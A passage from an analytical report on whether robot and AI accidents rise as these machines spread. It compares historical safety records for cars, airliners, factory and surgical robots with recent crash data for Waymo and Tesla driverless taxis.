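Even in a good record, first reports can get the severity of an accident wrong. Tesla originally described a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then amended the report to mention that a victim had gone to hospital (Fortune, 2026). NHTSA expects companies to update about 4% of their five-day reports on driverless crashes and 9% of those on driver assistance, so crashes in the most recent months may look slightly less severe than they were. Determining severity takes much more work in the AI Incident Database. When *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, only 214 incidents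 had been classified under the scheme that separates kinds of harm and distinguishes actual from potential harm.

### Home robots and black boxes

None of these records allows the test for home robots. The Standing General Order covers only public roads, and employers' reporting duties don't apply to a family with a robot mower. An owner who trips over a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have to report it to anyone. If the fall leads to a hospital visit, the doctor may well record the fall without mentioning the robot. NHTSA notes that makers of privately owned cars may never hear of a crash. This problem is likely to be worse indoors, where there are no police reports or passing witnesses.

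People's exposure to robots is just as poorly known. Shipments give a rough upper limit on how many robots are in use but not how many hours they work, and a humanoid that is in storage for most of the year poses little risk. Makers of internet-connected robots could count the hours but have little reason to publish them. If household accidents became ten times as common over the next few years, the first sign might be a few viral videos, which would also appear if the accident rate had not changed.

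The World Economic Forum (2022) describes a proposed "ethical black box" that would help explain robot accidents. It comes from RoboTIPS, a research project on robots that interact with people. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would log what the robot sensed and what it did in response, in a form suited to each type of robot. An investigator could then tell, for example, whether a care robot misheard its user or heard correctly and did the wrong thing. Such logs would make it easier to distinguish AI accidents from motor failures and human mistakes, which is hard to do with present records. Even in the federal crash file, companies can ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential, and readers often need that account to judge the cause.

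It also matters who holds the log. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light and a city bus hit it. The bus driver had braked sharply, and up to nine standing passengers were hurt. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the transport authority alleged that the robot left before the police came. Starship, the robot's operator, replied that its telemetry showed the robot at the roadside for several minutes. Starship was a party to the dispute and also owned the evidence. A black box would settle such disputes only if an outside investigator could read it and trust that nobody had edited it. Some commenters asked NHTSA for independent verification of crash reports in 2026, but the agency decided this was unnecessary for now.

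Black boxes alone would not make accident rates measurable. If investigators open them only after an accident, they do not learn how many hours other robots worked without an accident. Counting those hours would require each robot to send its running time to a central register. A proposal on Robohub, a robotics website, would give robots licence plates and list their owners and operators in a database, which would at least show how many robots there are. In homes, though, both ideas raise privacy problems, since a full log of what a household robot sensed is also a recording of the household.

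## Accidents as earlier machines spread: cars, aircraft, factory and surgical robots

Cars offer the fullest test of the second premise because they went from a novelty to something most American households own while officials counted deaths and miles. In the table, the 1921 and 1972 figures come from the federal government's historical series. The later figures come from *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP, with mileage calculated from deaths and death rates.

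| Year | Deaths on US roads | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 billion | 24.1 |
| 1972 (peak) | 54,589 | 1.26 trillion | 4.33 |
| 2015 | 35,484 | 3.09 trillion | 1.15 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3.13 trillion | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3.33 trillion | 1.10 |

For half a century American roads followed the pattern that the premise predicts for robots. Between 1921 and 1972 the death rate per mile fell by 82%, but Americans came to drive 23 times as far, and yearly deaths quadrupled. Then the pattern reversed. Driving has grown another 2.6-fold since 1972, the rate has fallen by three-quarters, and deaths are down by a third. (Deaths are an imperfect stand-in for accidents, since better emergency medicine saves lives without preventing a single crash, but nobody counted minor crashes consistently for a century.)

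Slower growth in driving explains the fall in road deaths after 1972 better than safety law does. Congress passed the first federal vehicle-safety act in 1966, and seat belts, drink-driving campaigns and airbags followed, but deaths per mile fell more slowly after the peak (about 2.6% a year) than before it (about 3.3%). Growth in mileage changed more, slowing from 6.3% a year to 1.9%. Total deaths began to fall once mileage was growing more slowly than deaths per mile were falling.

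The laws still mattered, because without them the rate might have levelled off once the easy improvements ran out. Charles Kahane, an analyst at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Rules about how people use a machine can work faster than redesigning it. During the oil shortage of 1973–74, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph, and deaths fell from 54,052 to 45,196 in a year, although Americans drove only 2–3% less. The shortage also changed when and why people drove, so the speed limit doesn't account for the whole drop.

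The rate can worsen just as quickly. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% less than the year before, yet traffic deaths rose by 7% and deaths per mile driven rose by 21%. Nearly all the cars were the same, so an accident rate depends on the people around a machine as well as the machine itself, and engineers control only part of it.

The number of car accidents can still rise, even though cars have been around for a century and have their own regulator. According to TRIP, US deaths per mile driven were 4% lower in 2025 than in 2015, but people drove 7% more, so total deaths were 3% higher. NHTSA (2026) ranks the 2025 death rate as the second-lowest since its records began in 1975. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that deaths fell from 17,175 in the first half of 2025 to 16,750 in the first half of 2026, while mileage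 rose by 0.8%.

Between 2020 and 2025, total road deaths fell by 6%, but pedestrian deaths rose by 5% and cyclist deaths by 29%. Seat belts and airbags don't protect either group. Robots in public places will mostly endanger people who are not using them, so pedestrian deaths may be a better guide to their risks than total road deaths.

### Smeed's formula

In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed tried to capture the relationship between cars and deaths in one equation. In *Some Statistical Aspects of Road Safety Research*, Smeed compared 20 countries using figures for 1938 and found that their road deaths roughly fitted

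D = 0.0003 × (N × P²)^(1/3)

where D is deaths per year, N is the number of motor vehicles and P is the population. Dividing both sides by N gives

D/N = 0.0003 × (N/P)^(−2/3)

so deaths per vehicle depend only on how many vehicles there are per person. If the population is steady, each doubling of vehicles cuts deaths per vehicle by 37% and raises total deaths by 26%. This resembles a learning curve with a slope of two-thirds, although Smeed obtained it by comparing countries at one moment, not by following any of them over time.

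The formula worked well for a while. For 1972, when the US had roughly 120 million vehicles and 210 million people, it gives about 52,000 deaths, within 5% of the true number. But for 2025, with about 290 million vehicles and 340 million people, it gives about 97,000 deaths, more than two and a half times the true number.

Under Smeed's formula, deaths can't fall while vehicles and population both grow, so nobody relying on it in 1972 could have known that deaths had peaked. Anyone who extends the trend from a new robot's first few years to 2040 risks the same mistake. Their forecast could also be too low if the rate stops improving early.

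### Airliners

Air travel is the best counterexample to the second premise. Deaths in airliner crashes rose as flying spread, passing 2,000 worldwide in 1972. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold drop. Over about the same period, the number of passengers grew about 11-fold, from roughly 400 million a year in the early 1970s to 4.5 billion in 2019. Together, these changes suggest that yearly deaths fell by about 70%.

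Air traffic grew by more than 5% a year, not much slower than American driving did before 1972, when road deaths were still rising. Flying avoided a similar rise in deaths because the risk per flight fell by more than 7% a year, over twice as fast as the risk per mile on the roads.

This is partly because equipment improved. Jet engines became more reliable, and cockpits acquired instruments that warn pilots of rising ground or another aircraft. But airlines also learn from accidents in a way that motorists don't. An independent agency normally investigates each serious crash and publishes the cause, and regulators can then require every airline flying that type of aircraft to fix it. Airlines learn from each other's accidents and from many near misses, whereas the makers in Trobaugh's model learn only from their own accidents. There are also few airlines, and they employ professional pilots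 whom they can retrain.

Aviation has also had a fault that spread through shared software. Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world then grounded the whole fleet. They could do this because they knew where every aircraft was and had the power to stop it from flying.

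### Factory robots in the United States

Factory robots are a closer comparison for robots in everyday life, though few have used AI. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of work deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description. The 41 deaths already mentioned, which come from this search, were spread evenly, with seven in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. Over almost the same years, factories worldwide went from installing about 50,000 industrial robots a year to 400,000. Layne had no count of robots in American workplaces, but deaths per robot must have fallen a good deal for the total to stay level.

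The circumstances of the deaths changed more than their number. Maintenance appeared in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that, so deaths with no reference to maintenance fell from 11 to 6. Some of this change may be an artefact, because from 2011 the census allowed much longer descriptions, which would include maintenance more often. But the same change would be expected if fences kept people away from working robots and left the danger to those who had to go inside. In one case, a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

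Injuries are more common than deaths, so they are more useful for tracking trends. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined claims to the state's public insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases, and three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076 as robot-related. Of these, 85% were minor, involving only medical care or at most seven days off work. Six workers were permanently and totally disabled, and one claim was for a death.

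Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Claims from manufacturing, which accounted for three-quarters of the total, fell by 66%, from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards for robots contributed, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable figures on how many workers each employer had.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Ohio had about 950,000 factory jobs in 2001 and about 660,000 in 2020. If robot claims had fallen in step with jobs, they would have gone from 68 to about 47. By this rough estimate, job losses can explain nearly half of the drop in claims, and claims per factory worker roughly halved.

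But recorded injuries and illnesses also fell across US manufacturing, from 8.1 to 3.1 per 100 full-time workers between 2001 and 2020, although the recording rules changed in 2002. If the 47 robot claims had fallen by the same proportion, workers would have filed about 18, slightly fewer than the 23 they did file. So robot injuries in Ohio fell no faster than ordinary factory injuries, which makes it hard to credit robot standards. The risk per robot probably still fell steeply, since robots were becoming more common. The final year is also a poor endpoint, because the pandemic closed factories for part of 2020.

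Very few of the injuries in the 1,076 "robot-related" claims would be AI accidents, and few resemble what could happen on a pavement. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of the claims. Another 21% were for overexertion, including back strains from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and 11% were for falls, slips and trips. At least 19% involved a robot that was powered off. Reviewers classified only 34 claims as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, and 64 as involving one that moved around.

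Suresh and colleagues also say that claims in the service sector rose from six to eight, but the increase was not statistically significant. It is weak evidence that robots are leaving the factory, because most of the sector's claims over the two decades came from temporary-work agencies, and 98 of those 114 claims involved people sent to work in manufacturing. These temporary workers often have less training and don't know the workplace.

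### Factory robots in Germany

Germany has better figures, because one organisation records accidents nationwide and the number of robots is known. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, recorded between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year with industrial robots from 2005 to 2012. An accident is notifiable if the worker loses more than three days of work. The number of robots rose from 126,000 to 161,988 over those years, and DGUV describes the trend in accidents as downward. The accident figures include some simpler automatic machines, such as gantries, so they overstate the number for robots alone.

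Such accidents averaged 276 a year, of which seven were severe. Universität Kassel's *Robotik und KI* compares this with about 932,000 workplace accidents of all kinds. It still predicts that the robots' share will grow as more of them work directly with people, which would make the second premise true in workplaces.

The more recent German figures appear in *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, from the Danish robot maker Universal Robots. David Brandt, a technology officer there, got the data from Matthias Umbreit, a robot-safety specialist at one of the insurers. Brandt reports 169 notifiable accidents involving robots in 2018, under 0.5% of the 35,732 accidents with stationary machinery. He divided each year's accidents by the estimated number of robots in use and found that the rate fell by 6% to 7% a year between 2013 and 2020, ending at 0.00043 accidents per robot.

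A robot maker has an interest in this result, but the insurer's earlier figures are consistent with it. The last year, 2020, does look odd. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 230,000 robots in Germany that year, so Brandt's rate implies about 100 accidents. That is 40% fewer than in 2018, a much faster fall than the trend. The pandemic reduced workplace accidents of every kind in 2020, so a trend line that ends that year will look steeper than it should.

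German workplaces were becoming safer anyway. *Zahl der Unfälle am Arbeitsplatz sinkt*, from the German economics news service iwd, reports that accidents per 1,000 full-time workers fell by more than a third between 2002 and 2017, or nearly 3% a year. The accident rate per robot fell about twice as fast, but it isn't directly comparable with a rate per worker. If fewer people work near each robot than before, the rate per robot can fall even if an hour spent beside one is as dangerous as ever.

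The number of robot accidents in Germany could fall because the number of robots grew slowly, by about 4.5% a year from 2012 to 2020. Combined with a 6.5% yearly fall in accidents per robot, that growth implies about 2% fewer accidents each year (1.045 × 0.935 ≈ 0.98). If the number of robots had grown by 10% a year with the same improvement, accidents would have risen by nearly 3% a year.

Brandt also compares the robot's yearly accident risk of 0.043% with 8% for a forklift truck, which would make the forklift 186 times as dangerous. The comparison is unfair because the forklift figure is an American estimate that may count much milder accidents, and because forklifts drive among workers while most factory robots stand behind a fence.

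German investigators found that more than three-quarters of accidents with industrial robots from 2010 to 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault, the same weak point their American counterparts found (Umbreit 2021, in *Industrierobotik*). An earlier analysis of 52 severe accidents put 77% under "production/fault" and only 10% under maintenance and cleaning (Umbreit 2019, in *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*). Part of the danger is that a robot waiting for a part looks just like one that is switched off. DGUV explains that robots are linked to other machines in long sequences, wait motionless for a signal, and then start unexpectedly.

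### Whether injuries rise before they fall

The American and German figures begin decades after the first robots arrived, so they could have missed an early bad patch. Suresh and colleagues cite three works for the claim that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years of robot use and fell later as safety regulation took hold. One of the three is an analysis of 77 severe robot injuries in the US and another draws lessons from individual accidents, so neither could easily show such a trend. The claim seems to rest on the third, by Yang and colleagues, which appeared in *Safety Science* in 2022 under the title *Robot Application and Occupational Injuries: Are Robots Necessarily Safer?*

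The journal editorial *Frontiers in Occupational Health and Safety Management* summarises the same work a little differently, reporting that robots had no lasting effect on occupational injuries and could increase them in developing countries. In both summaries, any rise was temporary or local. They also suggest that injuries might rise because a factory can buy a robot in a month, while fences, training and inspectors take years.

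This is modest evidence for the second premise, and it covers all injuries in industries that adopt robots, not just injuries that robots cause. But it fits the history of the car, which spread for more than half a century before the first federal safety act.

### Surgical robots

Accidents involving surgical robots increased because the number of operations grew enormously while the chance of an accident in each one stayed about the same. The Register's *Robot surgeons kill 144 patients, hurt 1,391, malfunction 8,061 times* (2015) describes how researchers at MIT, Rush University Medical Center and the University of Illinois studied reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. Surgeons carried out about 1.7 million robotic operations between 2007 and 2013. Homa Alemzadeh, the study's lead author, and colleagues put the rate at roughly 83 reported injuries and deaths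 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards.

Some of the reports were specific about what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks burned the patient | 193 | Not given |
| A piece of the instrument fell into the patient | 119 | 1 |
| The robot switched itself off or moved wrongly | 52 | 2 |
| The surgeon's video image failed | 18 | Not given |

For most of the deaths and injuries, the reports gave only "malfunction", which could mean the machine failed or the surgeon made a mistake. A surgeon at a console directed every movement of these robots, so hardly any of the accidents would count as AI accidents.

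The rate may not have improved because the machines had faults that nobody fixed. But the average could also have stayed level even as individual surgeons improved, because each newly equipped hospital had surgeons who had never used the robot, and experienced surgeons moved on to harder operations. Injuries and deaths made up a much larger share of adverse events in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in gynaecology or urology, and the researchers thought that complexity and less practice with the robot could explain this. Reporting may have changed as well. Manufacturers can report only what somebody at the hospital tells them, and lawsuits or press coverage can prompt a burst of reports about old operations.

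AI has since come into use in surgery, and the early figures are hard to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added machine learning in 2021. US regulators had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change, and at least 100 in the years after it. These reports don't establish that the AI was at fault. Some or all of the increase could also be due to wider use of the system, but it is unclear how many more operations used it after 2021.

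### Injuries that robots prevent and injuries they bring

The studies so far count accidents with robots, but measuring the net effect on workers requires counting all of their injuries. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues did this in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022) by comparing American areas with more and less exposure to industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical gap between areas, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. That is a large effect, given that American manufacturing now records about three per 100. In Germany, they found a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability.

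Robot accidents in Ohio are few compared with the injuries that Gihleb and colleagues found robots preventing. The Ohio insurer received an average of 54 robot claims a year from an industrial state. If robots spare even one in a thousand of Ohio's factory workers an injury each year, that is hundreds of people. Presses and paint shops injure many people in unremarkable ways, and when a robot takes over the job, the injuries it prevents leave no record.

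Gihleb and colleagues also found harms outside the injury statistics. American areas with more robots had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental-health problems, a pattern they did not find in Germany, likely because American workers were more at risk of losing their jobs. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* describes how such effects might spread to other sectors, where displaced workers compete for jobs and put pressure on the people already there.

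Another Chinese study, *Green workspace and urban health*, found that workers in cities with more robots rated their workplaces slightly safer, by 0.019 points for each unit of robot adoption. The survey asked whether safety protection met national standards, so these ratings don't measure how often workers were hurt.

Whether robots make warehouses safer can depend on which injuries one counts. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% less common in the robotic warehouses, but less severe ones were about 77% more common. The robots bring shelves to the workers, who no longer walk long distances or push heavy carts. Instead, they stand in one place and repeat the same reaching movement at a faster pace.

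Suppose a warehouse without robots has 100 severe and 100 minor injuries a year. With these percentages, robots would change that to 60 severe and 177 minor, raising the total from 200 to 237 although fewer people were badly hurt. The total rises in any warehouse that, without robots, has more than about 52 minor injuries for every 100 severe ones. A newspaper could truthfully report either that robots had made the warehouse more dangerous or that they had made it safer.

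These results also weaken a common argument for automation, that robots could prevent many repetitive strain injuries. Brandt makes this argument, noting that about 9% of American adults had such an injury within a three-month period. Robots could prevent them by taking over the whole repetitive task, but in Amazon's warehouses they took over the walking and left people with the repetitive part. The extra injuries there aren't robot accidents in the ordinary sense, because a worker can develop a sore shoulder without a robot touching anyone.

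### What robots in public places have in common with these machines

The table sets the machines side by side.

| Machine and period | Use | Accident or death rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1921–1972 | 23 times as many miles | Down 82% | Quadrupled |
| US cars, 1972–2025 | 2.6 times as many miles | Down 75% | Down a third |
| Airliners, early 1970s to about 2020 | About 11 times as many passengers | Down 97% | Down about 70% |
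| US factory robots (deaths), 1992–2017 | Rose, by an unknown amount | Fell | Level |
| German factory robots, 2013–2020 | Up about 4.5% a year | Down 6–7% a year | Fell |
| US surgical robots, 2007–2013 | Rose steeply | Level | Rose |

The number of accidents fell where the accident rate fell faster than use grew. Airlines had the fastest long-run improvement among these machines, at a little over 7% a year, which would offset growth in use of about 8% a year. The use of robots in public places is growing far faster. American driverless mileage more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and humanoid shipments may grow more than thirtyfold between 2024 and 2026. A young machine can improve faster than an old one, and the rate of reported driverless crashes fell by about 40% in that year, but when mileage triples, the rate must fall by two-thirds just to keep the number of crashes level. On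 growth alone, these robots resemble the cars of the 1920s, whose use grew faster than their accident rate fell.

The death toll from cars peaked when growth in driving slowed. If public robots follow the same course, the second premise will be true for years or decades and then become false. How long it stays true depends on how large the market is, which nobody knows for household robots.

Factories could also keep people away from their robots, which will be hard to do elsewhere. DGUV's *Networked automation and robotization* notes that industrial robots must stand behind guards, whereas service robots work in changing surroundings, usually interact directly with people, and may meet children and older people. A city can't fence off a delivery robot or train everyone who walks past it. Factory robots became a small risk partly because few people could reach them, so their low accident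 figures are weak evidence of how the same arm would behave in a kitchen.

The accidents that remained in factories may be a better guide. Most happened when a robot stopped and someone went to fix the problem. Robots in public will also stop, on kerbs, in doorways and halfway up stairs, and the person who goes to help will often be a passer-by or the owner's child, who won't know whether the machine is off or only paused. DGUV adds that highly automated systems can leave people without the practical experience to react quickly when something goes wrong. That concern is about trained workers, and an owner who has never had to intervene would presumably be even less prepared.

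Some public robots, though, are run more like airliners than cars. A driverless taxi company operates its own vehicles, records what each one sensed, and can withdraw or correct the whole fleet at once. If independent investigators examined serious accidents and published what they found, every company could learn from each one, as airlines do. Few countries have such a system for robots. A household robot that a family buys from one of fifty makers is more like a private car in 1921. The owner decides how to use it, nobody records how many hours it is used, and each maker learns mainly from its own mistakes.

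## Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the only everyday robots with a long public record of both miles driven and crashes, so they are the best test so far of the second premise.

### Fleets and miles

By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Most of the cars operate in a few cities. In September, Bloomberg estimated that there were more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

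By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five cities its safety data cover. The total was about 170 million at the end of 2025 and 220 million at the end of March, so the company added roughly 50 million miles in each quarter. Paid rides also seem to have barely grown. Waymo gave 500,000 a week in March and reported "more than 500,000" in October, although its fleet had grown by about a third. Exposure to accidents can apparently level off for months even while a company is buying cars.

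Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and started removing the monitors in January 2026. By November it had driverless cars in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Texas had authorised 1,958 of Tesla's driverless cars by 4 December, more than Waymo has there, though an authorised car may not be carrying passengers yet. Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles, with about 3.3 million by October. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026.

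China has fleets of similar size. Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had around 1,000 cars by early 2026. NHTSA's data does not include their crashes in China, so the comparisons that follow cover only the United States.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The comparison has five steps.

1. **Count Waymo's crashes.** Waymo starts with the crashes it has reported to NHTSA. It keeps those in which one of its cars was in traffic without a human driver and something touched it, whoever was at fault. It drops crashes involving legally parked Waymos, and crashes that a Waymo may have helped cause without contact, because police data on human drivers omit the equivalent cases.
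2. **Sort them by severity.** A crash counts as an injury crash if it hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo. For serious injuries and deaths, Waymo requests the police report and checks how the officer classed the injury.
3. **Build a human benchmark.** Waymo takes police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
4. **Adjust for location.** Some parts of a county are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by how much of its own driving happens there.
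5. **Adjust for underreporting.** Waymo raises the human injury rate by about 47% to allow for crashes that police never hear of, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Because of the second step, Waymo's figures include some crashes that the company could hardly have prevented. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes one in Los Angeles in July 2026, in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo. Waymo reported a crash with a serious injury, although its car had not hit the pedestrian.

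The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The average vehicle therefore crashed 3.3 times per million miles, whereas dividing crashes by miles gives 1.9. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

### Results to June 2026

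| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles (271.3 × 0.67), and human drivers would have had about 1,023 (271.3 × 3.77). The difference is the 841 crashes Waymo says it avoided.

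Driverless taxis can add to the number of AI accidents while reducing the total number of injury crashes. Waymo's cars have driven about 100 million more miles since December 2025. If their crash rate stayed the same, they were in about 67 more injury crashes over those miles. Human drivers would have had about 377 over the same distance, so if Waymo's cars replaced human driving mile for mile, there were about 310 fewer injury crashes overall.

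An unchanged rate is a fair assumption. Waymo's March update, *From the road* (2026), also reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and so did the company's next update in June. This measure showed no further improvement as Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles.

If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives as far as it does now, the fleet will cover about 20 million miles a week. At today's rates, it would have about 13 injury crashes a week, or 700 a year, compared with fewer than three a week now. Human drivers would have about 3,900 a year over the same distance. The news media would therefore have far more Waymo crashes to report, even though city streets would be safer than if people drove those miles.

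The difference is largest for serious crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55, which works out at about three crashes instead of 58. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99% due to chance alone. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Even nine such crashes would be 84% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers.

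The type of crash matters too:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's 182 crashes were rear-end collisions. The figures don't show which car hit the other, but other drivers probably hit the taxi in many of these collisions. Those crashes are part of the floor in the learning curves, the crash rate that more experience doesn't reduce.

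Few of the 182 injury crashes are therefore likely to be AI accidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found Waymo at fault in 8% of crashes serious enough for a police report, and fault unclear in another 8%. If the same shares apply to injury crashes, Waymo's cars were at fault in about 15 and possibly in another 15. A few more may be AI accidents, because a car can cause a crash without being legally at fault.

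### Objections and replies

According to Quartz, critics complain that most of this analysis comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo's methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can download the mileage data, the crash list and the benchmark. Waymo also quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who considers the conclusions stronger because the results agree across cities. But Waymo still chose the methods, and checking its calculations does not test those choices.

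Outsiders can test the effect of adjusting for underreporting. Without the adjustment, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Another check is that Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, a comparison for which it does not adjust the human figure.

Insurers have reached similar results in different ways. IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in three states from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with an injury or death. A study by Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims depend more on liability than crash reports do, which probably favours Waymo because other drivers often hit its cars.

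The effect of location is harder to check. The benchmark rate for human drivers is about 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate varies much less. The percentage for each city therefore depends mainly on its human drivers, or on how well the benchmark describes them. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a study in which Phoenix has the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers. In Waymo's injury data, Phoenix has the second-narrowest gap of the five cities. Robotaxis do better than human drivers in both, but the ranking of cities evidently depends on the measure.

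The benchmark describes average drivers, some of whom are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive person would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that such people's crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can compare its cars with newer vehicles, which have better safety equipment, and in the Swiss Re study its advantage over those was almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

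Some of Waymo's cars are empty, which must lower the injury count a little. This can't explain most of the difference, because injuries to people outside the car also count and airbags deploy even in empty cars.

Empty driving matters more for the net effect. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger. Waymo therefore drives about two miles to carry a passenger one mile. Since a human-driven mile leads to as many injury crashes as 5.6 Waymo miles (3.77 ÷ 0.67), the total still falls if at least 36% of the passenger miles replace miles someone would have driven. Waymo understates its own case when it says crashes would rise only if it increased total driving by more than 80%.

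The results do not apply to freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too few miles on them. Its early experience there was poor. In 2026 it paused freeway rides after one of its cars sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. In November, California's motor vehicle department ordered it off freeways again after two more incidents. In one, Waymos drove through a construction zone, and in the other, a Waymo tried to overtake a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The data also include hardly any driving in snow, which will matter as Waymo moves into Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis.

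### Tesla's crash rate

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' cars. Cruise's cars crashed more often in the same city, and Tesla's use cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

The argument over Tesla began with its supervised taxis, each of which carried a safety monitor. In January 2026, Electrek estimated that they had one crash per 55,000 miles, while human drivers had one police-reported crash per 500,000. By these figures, the taxis crashed about nine times as often. Electrek noted that human drivers have a crash about every 200,000 miles if unreported ones are included, which lowers the ratio to 3.6.

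In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim about its driverless cars, but the federal rules have no "notable" category. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic who works from NHTSA's file, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Those 24 crashes occurred over nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million miles, compared with 5.4 for all automated vehicles in 2025, a figure collected partly under broader reporting rules.

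Tesla's July figure suggests that its crashes grew more slowly than its miles, contrary to what Motorhead argues. If the driverless cars had at least six crashes in their first 380,000 miles, their rate was at least about 16 per million miles. The remaining crashes, at most 18 over about 1.6 million miles, give a rate of at most about 11 per million. On these numbers, Tesla's crashes multiplied while its cars became safer, as the second premise allows, although the mileage comes from Tesla and the periods may not match exactly.

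There isn't yet enough data to compare Tesla's injury rate with Waymo's. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If that was the only injury crash in 2 million miles, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from far below Waymo's to four times as high.

Headlines about Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, show how easily a crash count can mislead. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes since the car's launch in September. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of them happened in driverless service, none at more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board.

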